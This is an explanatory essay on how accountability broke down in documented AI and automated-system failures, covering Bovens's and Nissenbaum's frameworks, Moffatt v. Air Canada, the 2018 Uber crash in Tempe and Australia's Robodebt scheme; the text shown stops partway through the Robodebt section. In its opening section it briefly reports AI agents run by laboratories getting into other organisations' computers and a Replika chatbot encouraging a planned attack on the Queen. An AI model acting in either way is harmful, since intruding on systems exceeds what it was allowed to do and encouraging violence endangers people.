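# How accountability broke down in documented AI failures

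## What does it mean to hold someone accountable for an AI failure?

Accountability is the duty of a person or an organisation to explain its conduct to someone who can judge it. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because organisations now let software make many decisions that drivers, clerks and officials used to make. When one of those decisions causes harm, it can be hard to find anyone who must answer for it. In 2018 a test car running on Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation to demand money back from people on welfare, many of whom did not owe it. In 2026 AI agents run by AI laboratories got into other organisations' computers. Such agents use tools to carry out a series of actions with little step-by-step human approval. AI failures often involve a developer, which builds the system, and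 a deployer, which puts it to use, though sometimes these are the same firm.

### Bovens's definition and five questions

People use "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, likened the word to a dustbin full of good intentions. He was writing about the European Union, which critics accused of "accountability deficits", and he wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether an agency was accountable. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

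A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal or a journalist, and need not be the actor's superior. Consequences range from fines and criminal penalties to a resignation or a ruined reputation. Bovens avoided the word "sanction" partly because ombudsmen are often good at securing redress, even though in many countries they cannot formally punish anyone. He still required that consequences be possible, because otherwise an organisation is only handing out information. He did not count transparency as accountability either, because an institution can publish a great deal without any particular body scrutinising it.

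Five questions turn the definition into something one can put to any failure:

1. Who is the actor?
2. Who is the forum?
3. What did the actor explain, and did it have to?
4. Who judged the explanation?
5. What consequence followed?

It is often hard to decide whether the actor was obliged to explain its conduct. Bovens accepts informal and even self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, but excludes cases where the actor is free to give whatever account it likes. The two are hard to tell apart when a company writes up its own failure. Different bodies can also be responsible for hearing the account, judging it and punishing the actor. For example, an audit office may expose mismanagement and then depend on parliament to press a minister, who then presses the agency.

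### Cause, blame and liability

In ordinary speech, "responsible" can mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing causal responsibility, role-responsibility (the tasks and duties that come with a job), legal liability and moral responsibility. The paper sets a low threshold for causation. An actor is a cause if its conduct was a necessary element in some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. A faulty sensor, the engineer who chose it and the manager who cut the testing budget can therefore all be causes of one crash. The software can be a cause too, but Porter and colleagues hold that it has no legal or moral duties, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently.

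A court can find that an AI product contributed to a harm without holding the product's maker accountable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he meant to kill the Queen, and the chatbot encouraged him. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason he acted but, according to Krook, did not focus on Replika's liability.

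Accountability can work as intended without moral blame. Under the hierarchical arrangement Bovens describes, a minister answers to parliament for the whole department, including mistakes by officials the minister has never met. Parliament may call for the minister's resignation even if no one thinks the minister personally did wrong.

Legal liability and accountability can each exist without the other. A company can pay to settle a lawsuit without ever explaining itself, while an ombudsman's critical report can force an agency to explain itself and make amends where no court would have ordered payment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on who must pay compensation hides much of what is useful in the idea of responsibility.

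### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that reliance on computers was eroding accountability, and she named four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restated the barriers for machine learning, in which developers fit a system to data instead of writing out its rules. Nissenbaum started from Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. The barriers interfere with different parts of this judgement.

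The problem of many hands makes it hard to identify who caused a failure, because so many people contributed to it that no single one seems responsible. Bovens describes the same problem in government, where many officials handle a decision and those who wrote a rule have often left before it goes wrong. In software, a firm may have nobody in charge of all development decisions. Separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault. Cooper and colleagues add the stages of machine learning, in which one group defines the task and picks the data, another chooses and trains the model, and a third monitors it in use. Any of these groups may have started from a model that another company trained, which also had many contributors.

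Calling software errors "bugs" obscures the fault, because if everyone accepts bugs as a natural hazard, no particular error counts as carelessness. Cooper and colleagues think that machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because a statistical model is expected to be wrong some of the time. They imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that was 94 per cent accurate in testing. The developer can describe each missed cancer as one of the errors it had predicted. If accuracy falls well below 94 per cent once hospitals use the system, the developer can call that a bug too, and avoid admitting that it was negligent or that the model performs poorly on new patients.

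Blaming the computer means holding a machine responsible when a person should be. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helped cause the harm but intended nothing. Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" for the same reason. Though well meant, it shifts attention from developers and owners to the technology. Blame can also fall on the wrong person, and Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, notes that it tends to reach the operator nearest the system, the position that Madeleine Clare Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

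Under ownership without liability, software firms keep the rights to their products but disclaim responsibility for harm, typically through terms that a customer accepts by opening a box or clicking a button. People may have no way to hold the maker accountable, even when everyone knows who made the faulty product.

Cooper and colleagues trace these barriers to the way firms produce software and institutions absorb it, so they expect better practice and better law to weaken them. They consider tracing a harm back through borrowed models a solvable technical problem. Bovens offers forums a blunter way to handle the problem of many hands, which is to treat the organisation as the actor and determine later who inside it did what.

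### The responsibility gap

People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that neither can be morally responsible or liable for the behaviour of a machine that learns, because in principle they can no longer predict it. Better record-keeping would not solve this problem. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

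Being unable to predict a particular output does not seem enough to clear a firm of responsibility. The firm may know very well that some outputs will be bad, and people still decide to release the system. Porter and colleagues' causal test will usually identify too many contributors rather than none. Even if no one could be blamed, the firm could still be held accountable, because a forum can ask why it released the system, what testing it did and how it responded to warnings.

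Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *No One to Blame*. They argue that in some arrangements of people, institutions and systems, no effort can produce accountability because no available actor could fill the role. An AI system cannot stand trial or feel remorse, and the person running it may be impossible to identify. They draw on Dan Davies's idea of the accountability sink, an arrangement that produces decisions for which no person answers. They built their framework from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals and applied it to one agentic system, so their study is better evidence of how experts see the problem than of how often forums fail. They also allow that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes, which puts them closer to Cooper and colleagues than the title suggests. The two groups still disagree about how much would have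 to change.

### A case where accountability held: Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt searched the airline's website that day for its reduced fare for bereaved relatives. A chatbot on the site replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, and applied for the reduction within the week.

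Air Canada refused. After Moffatt sent a screenshot, an employee conceded in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt says they did not accept. So far, the airline had given Moffatt something of an explanation, but Moffatt had no way to make it pay.

Moffatt then took the claim to the tribunal, a body in British Columbia that settles small disputes. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", though the decision does not attribute those words to the airline. He called this "a remarkable submission"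 and rejected it. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's reply. He also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that they reasonably relied on it and that they lost money as a result. Rivers found all five and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. (The decision contains two slips of C$10 each, one in adding up the ticket prices and one in working out the reduced fare for the outward flight. On its own figures the damages should have been C$670.88, which is C$20 more than Rivers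 awarded.)

The five questions are easy to answer here. The actor was Air Canada, the forum was the tribunal, Rivers judged, and the consequence was an order to pay. Air Canada's explanation was weak, because it disclosed nothing about what kind of chatbot it used and relied on contract terms without producing them. But a tribunal can hold silence against a party. When the airline offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, Rivers inferred that such evidence would not have helped it and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way. Air Canada also raised two of Nissenbaum's barriers, blaming the computer and disclaiming liability by contract, and Rivers rejected both.

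Nearly every circumstance favoured Moffatt. The same firm ran the website and sold the tickets, the loss was small and easy to calculate from the fares, and a screenshot preserved the chatbot's words. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, as the law firm Lerners notes, and it decided this one without an oral hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer. In a 2024 thread on a mailing list for legal scholars, Steve Hedley called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. His criticism is a fair warning against treating the ruling as settled law for harder cases, since Rivers did not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer or work out how the chatbot had produced its answer.

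### Why rule-based systems belong beside machine learning

Air Canada never described its chatbot, so readers of the decision cannot tell whether it was a learning system or followed a script. This did not affect the result, because Rivers asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care over accuracy, not whether it could have predicted the chatbot's reply. A commentary on Barry Sookman's legal website, *Moffatt v. Air Canada: A Misrepresentation by an AI Chatbot* (2024), therefore treats the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

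The four barriers to accountability are older than machine learning. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examines a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that was involved in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. Patients received massive overdoses, and some died. The machine's software was conventional, but *Therac-25*, a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, discusses the accidents in terms of the same four barriers. There is still a case for separating AI failures from failures of conventional software. Porter and colleagues limit "AI-enabled" to machine learning because, they argue, such systems reach goals without explicit instructions, which makes outcomes less certain.

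Rule-based systems also help test Matthias's argument about the unpredictability of learning machines. If any competent person could have predicted a program's output by reading its rules, and still nobody answers for it, that unpredictability cannot be the reason. The explanation must lie with the people and institutions around the program.

### What the published records can show

Published records limit how fully outsiders can answer the five questions, and these records differ in who writes them and what powers the writers have.

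| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or safety investigation | The sequence of events and its causes, often from recorded data and interviews | Guilt and liability; the investigators usually recommend changes and punish nobody |
| Public inquiry | Who knew what, especially where the inquiry can compel witnesses and documents | Guilt and liability; governments can decline to follow the recommendations |
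| Lawsuit or criminal charge | What one side alleges, sometimes with internal documents attached | Whether the allegations are true |
| Court or tribunal decision | The facts that the court found and the rule it applied | Whatever the parties did not argue or prove; a settled case may produce no findings |
| Regulator's filing or order | What a company told officials under a legal duty, and any penalty | Matters outside the regulator's powers |
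| Company post-mortem (a report on a failure, written after it) | Technical detail from logs that outsiders rarely see | What the company chose to omit |
| Outside investigation by researchers or journalists | Facts that the organisation did not volunteer | Whatever the investigators had no power to obtain |
| Incident database | That similar failures recur in different places | How common they are, since nobody counts the unreported ones |

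The Moffatt decision is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote and how the airline defended itself. It contains nothing on why the chatbot got the policy wrong, which is a typical limit of such decisions.

Company post-mortems are harder to place in Bovens's scheme. The company may explain more than a court would get out of it, but it also decides which questions to answer. Unless someone can ask other questions and the company would face consequences for refusing to answer, the post-mortem is only information in Bovens's sense, however candid it is. Outsiders sometimes supply the missing details, though this can take years. Leveson and Turner published previously unknown details of the Therac-25 accidents in 1993, six years after the last overdose.

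## Why was the safety driver the only person charged after the Uber crash in Tempe?

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 is one of the best-documented AI failures. Uber's test car recorded its sensor data and filmed its driver, and Uber gave the data to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) therefore reconstructs the last six seconds before impact in fractions of a second. Eleven of the Board's 19 findings concern Uber's technology or management, yet only Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver Uber paid to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was criminally charged.

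### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. It was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, and had been driving itself around a fixed test loop for 19 minutes.

Uber's software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and from a typical goal for objects of that type. A vehicle, for example, would normally continue along its lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its past positions. It treated any object classified as "other" as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

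| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
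| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer around; the software holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The one-second hold ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

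Uber called the one-second hold "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and the driver could take over, but no sound alerted her that the hold had begun. Uber had added the hold because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. Uber had designed the software to brake to its limit after that second only if this could prevent the crash entirely. If hard braking could only soften the impact, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently.

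Removing only the hold on braking would not have stopped the car in time. With deceleration increasing at 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes would have needed about 1.4 seconds to reach the software's maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. The software had already lost most of its time by repeatedly treating Herzberg as a new object.

The Volvo also came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed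 ideal sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, ran a similar car at a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either stopped in time or slowed sharply. After the crash, Uber resolved both conflicts by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority.

### Uber's decisions and Arizona's rules

The NTSB accepted that experimental software would make mistakes but faulted Uber for having too little in place to catch them. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two employees in each car, one at the wheel and one recording unusual events on a laptop. It then fitted a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that this let it run more cars. The remaining driver sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no colleague sat beside her to notice if she used a phone. Fortune (2019) noted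 that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

Supervisors rarely looked at footage from the car's driver-facing camera, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had completed the loop 73 times with the software driving and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

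Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan or safety management system (an organised way to identify risks, control them and check that the controls work). The head of operations was also the safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Uber trained its drivers to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and the drivers regularly met real ones on the road. Yet Uber had not designed its software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Streetsblog reports that Uber also acknowledged underestimating how difficult the drivers' job would be.

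The Arizona governor's 2015 order on self-driving cars required only that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, could direct its movement if necessary. A new order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies to confirm in writing that their cars met certain conditions, but only if they tested with nobody inside. Uber always had a driver in the car, so it submitted nothing. California, by contrast, required a permit. The federal road safety regulator invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them or evaluate the ones it received.

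### What the NTSB concluded

The Board named one probable cause: Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It then listed contributing factors:

- Uber's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- Uber's "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
- Uber's "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency"
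- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired (a blood test found methamphetamine)
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing"

The Board attributed all three of Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. "Automation complacency" means people monitor an automated system less well than they should, typically because it rarely fails.

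The NTSB does not assign fault or liability, so its list does not rank blame, even though Vasquez comes first. US law also bars the Board's reports from civil suits for damages. Uber gave its fullest explanation to the NTSB, which in Bovens's terms was a forum that could question and criticise the company but not punish it. The Board could only recommend that Uber finish building a safety management system, that Arizona require companies to apply before testing, and that the federal regulator make self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them.

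### What happened to Uber and Vasquez

Uber suspended its road tests the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor had the state withdraw Uber's permission to test there. In May 2018, Uber closed its Tempe operation and laid off Vasquez, whom it had already suspended. It resumed testing in December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two employees in each car.

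Within two weeks of the crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter on undisclosed terms. The settlement may have suited the family, but it removed the most likely chance for a civil jury to compare Uber's conduct with Vasquez's. Juries can divide fault in such cases, as a Florida jury did in 2025 between Tesla and a driver using its Autopilot.

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She had taken the case because the prosecutor for Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest. She did not explain her conclusion in detail in her letter, and she returned the question of whether to charge the driver, Vasquez, to Maricopa County. A grand jury there indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to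 three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, there was no trial at which her lawyers could have questioned Uber's managers about their decisions.

Without Polk's reasoning, any explanation of why Uber escaped charges is partly guesswork, but a likely one is that existing law covered Vasquez's conduct more directly than Uber's. Arizona already required drivers to take care to avoid pedestrians and banned them from watching video while driving. It had no rule on how many drivers a test car needed or how a company should supervise them. To charge Uber, a prosecutor would have had to rely on general criminal law and show that decisions by various engineers and managers, several of them defensible on their own, amounted to a crime. The difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to a harm is known as the problem of many hands.

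### Elish's argument

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, offers a broader explanation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure in a similar way, protecting the technology's reputation. She did not devise the idea to defend Vasquez: Elish's preprint of *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016) appeared two years before the crash. Her argument has roughly five steps:

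1. Many people share control over an automated system, including its designers, the managers who run it and the officials who regulate it.
2. The operator nevertheless keeps formal responsibility. US aviation rules, for example, hold the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft even if the autopilot does most of the flying.
3. The operator's remaining job is one that people do badly. They must watch a machine that usually works, then take over at the last moment when it fails.
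4. After an accident, the operator's mistake is the easiest one to see. Officials and journalists call it "human error", a phrase that rarely refers to the humans who designed the system.
5. The operator therefore takes more of the blame than their control over the system warrants, while the technology appears sound.

Elish's main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off emergency pumps that should have stayed on. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. On Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They mishandled a recoverable stall, and 228 people died. Elish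 found that news reports on both accidents focused on the operators, although official investigations described wider causes.

Two well-chosen accidents can illustrate a pattern without showing how common it is. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine. Its operators had no way to tell that it had malfunctioned, and by the time the overdoses became public, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident.

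The Tempe crash was that kind of accident. Soon afterward, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the driver. Television channels repeatedly showed footage of Vasquez looking down just before impact. When Elish published the final version of her paper, Vasquez had not yet been charged, but Elish noted that charges were possible. She wrote about public perceptions of blame, especially in the United States, and argued only that they could influence formal decisions. There is no direct evidence that they influenced the prosecutors.

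### The phone

Elish's argument is harder to apply to Vasquez than to the Air France pilots, who were struggling with a confusing emergency. Vasquez had an unobstructed view and working brakes. Streaming records show a television programme playing on her account for the whole trip. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. On the first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Her last long glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. She told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its log showed no activity. The phone was out of the camera's view, so the NTSB had to infer what she was looking at, though the inference seems strong.

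She could probably also have saved Herzberg's life. Four days after the crash, a Tempe police officer driving the same road at night saw a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. The NTSB allowed for the possibility that a real driver might not have noticed Herzberg while the car was still coming round a curve. It calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight would have stopped the car in time. Overall, it thought an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to react.

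One reply, based on Elish's third premise, is that Uber gave Vasquez a job in which lapses were predictable. The NTSB cites research on automation complacency, including work on air traffic control and the grounding of a passenger ship. It concludes that people are very poor at watching automation for failures and get worse as the automation gets more reliable. It called Vasquez's prolonged distraction a typical effect of this complacency. Uber's competitors also knew of the difficulty. According to Elish, Google had already changed the direction of its self-driving programme after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a person.

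This is a strong argument against Uber but a weaker defence of Vasquez. The research explains well why someone's attention drifts after an uneventful hour, but it explains less well why a driver would have a programme playing before the car reached a public road, in breach of a rule she had been taught. The NTSB described the 26.5-second glance as deliberate.

Finding Uber at fault does not reduce Vasquez's responsibility, or vice versa. If a company employs hundreds of drivers to watch software that rarely goes wrong, some will stop watching, and Uber had already caught 18 using phones. A case like Vasquez's was therefore foreseeable, which makes Uber's decision to remove the second employee and its neglect of the camera footage look worse but does not make her conduct acceptable. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, its cars had a camera system that sounded a chime if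 the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Such a chime might well have interrupted Vasquez's last glance away from the road.

### How far the concept fits

Elish defined a moral crumple zone as a misattribution of responsibility to someone with limited control. Vasquez only partly fits this definition. She had no control over how the software classified Herzberg or when it braked, but she could have taken over at any moment, and the finding that she failed to do her job seems correct. The concept better fits the difference in consequences for Uber and Vasquez. Uber had much more control over the risk, but it lost a test site and paid a settlement, while Vasquez, its employee, got a criminal record.

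The concept also helps explain how having a human driver helped Uber legally. Because Vasquez was in the seat, Uber did not have to give Arizona even the written statement it required for empty cars, and the state had someone to whom ordinary traffic law applied. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites a warning by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price that adding a human to an automated system does not guarantee accountability. In Tempe, having a human in the car made it easier for the state not to ask how Uber managed a known risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) also finds poor management of known risks behind many industrial disasters. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, Arizona had still not changed its rules, so another company could have tested there as Uber had.

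## Who answered for Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

No official has stood trial over Australia's Robodebt scheme or the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which governments wrongly demanded money from people on benefits. Neither case had a single employee who was as obvious to charge as Rafaela Vasquez, who was alone in the car in the Tempe crash. Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019. In the Dutch scandal, which came to a head in 2019, the tax authority treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Both governments apologised and are still paying compensation.

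Robodebt's central calculation was a division that anyone could check by hand, and its software did not learn from data. It therefore lacked the unpredictability that Matthias blamed for responsibility gaps.

### How income averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS), while employers reported yearly pay to the tax office. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the Royal Commission into Robodebt, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses and documents. According to the overview of her report, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023), DHS compared the two sets of figures. Where they did not match and the recipient could not explain why, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period.

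Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the financial year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income she reported to DHS | None required, as she was not on benefits | A$0 |
| Income after averaging (A$26,000 ÷ 26) | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
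| Income she appears to have hidden | None | 13 × A$1,000 = A$13,000 |

Her debt would be less than A$13,000, because DHS would claim back only the benefit she would have lost if that income had been real. The error does not cancel out over the year. Averaging also halves her income for the first 13 fortnights, but she claimed no benefit then, so DHS owes her nothing. If her employer had given exact dates, the software would have assigned her pay to the right fortnights and found no mismatch, but employers only had to specify the financial year.

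### The burden of proof moved to the recipient

DHS had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the mismatch, required the employer to provide details. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

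Under Robodebt, a mismatch created a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The government planned to apply this to 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year as officers had been reviewing. It expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it through Robodebt, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

Disproving a debt was often impractical. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the DHS website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had since closed. DHS left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online, and many letters went to old addresses. Some people who logged on confirmed their correct yearly earnings without being warned that the software would average them. In the 2015 pilots,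 only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so DHS had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaging alone.

DHS could add a 10 per cent penalty, pass the debt to collectors and take the recipient's tax refund. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). The Royal Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

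Published Robodebt totals differ because they measure different things. In *Fearful and forceless*, Jones reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people, while Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The government collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 people.

### Who knew, and how the warnings stopped

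Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which oversaw social security policy, questioned income averaging before the scheme existed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Document library* dates their advice to 18 December 2014. They pointed out that the law required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income. According to policy advice from the same period, averaging could also produce wrong debts.

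In February 2015 DHS put the idea to ministers Marise Payne and Scott Morrison in a document recording DSS's view that the law would have to change. Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should work on the necessary legislation. By 3 March a version for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. The proposal still covered 866,857 reviews and was still projected to save over A$1 billion. Holmes therefore found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed averaging had been dropped.

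Eleven years later, investigators identified Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, as someone who had helped remove averaging from the text. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), he admitted that he had worded the amendments to make it look as if there would be no averaging. He also told two DSS officials that there would be none, though he knew that averaging was central to the plan.

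Splitting the work between two departments also helped keep the legal question open. SBS reported that DHS sought legal advice three times in 2015 without asking directly whether averaging was lawful. DSS had advice on the point but did not hand it over. DSS's failure to share it is a weak excuse for DHS, since DHS's own document for ministers had recorded what DSS thought.

By early 2017 the scheme was attracting public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that in January 2017 a DHS lawyer, Mark Gladman, told a colleague the arguments for averaging were "weak". He urged the department to seek urgent advice from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's law practice.

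DSS gave the Ombudsman a false account. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, left the 2014 advice out of the department's first reply. In the second, DSS claimed that DHS had changed how it would use averaging, that DSS had therefore stopped asking for legislation, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson knew all three claims were misleading.

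DHS received more warnings that July. The barrister Peter Hanks told a conference that averaging was unlawful, and a DHS lawyer in the audience sent a summary to Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* adds that a tax office director asked DHS for an assurance about how it used tax data, and told the department to stop using the data until it gave one.

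The Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous first-level decisions. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and each settled only the debt of the person who appealed, so winning did little to help others with the same problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important social security decisions and bringing significant ones to the attention of senior officials.

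In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent DSS a draft advice that averaging was not legal. Allyson Essex, a DSS manager, testified that she told a deputy secretary about it. As The Canberra Times reported, he replied that it was "really clear that it's legal". DSS never had the draft finalised, which let officials treat the question as unanswered. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not.

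In March 2019, while Madeleine Masterton was challenging her debt in the Federal Court, the Australian Government Solicitor advised DHS that the scheme was probably unlawful. DHS dropped the debt and so avoided a ruling, as InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) recounts. According to *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023), the government did not brief the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser, until August. It stopped income averaging in November, almost five years after the first DSS advice, and conceded another recipient's case the same month.

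### Who paid, and who was punished

In 2020 the government cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised. It also settled a class action for A$112 million, including legal costs. When the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021, the judge thought the evidence pointed to a blunder rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then obtained documents and testimony that he had not seen, and the claimants' lawyers, Gordon Legal, appealed.

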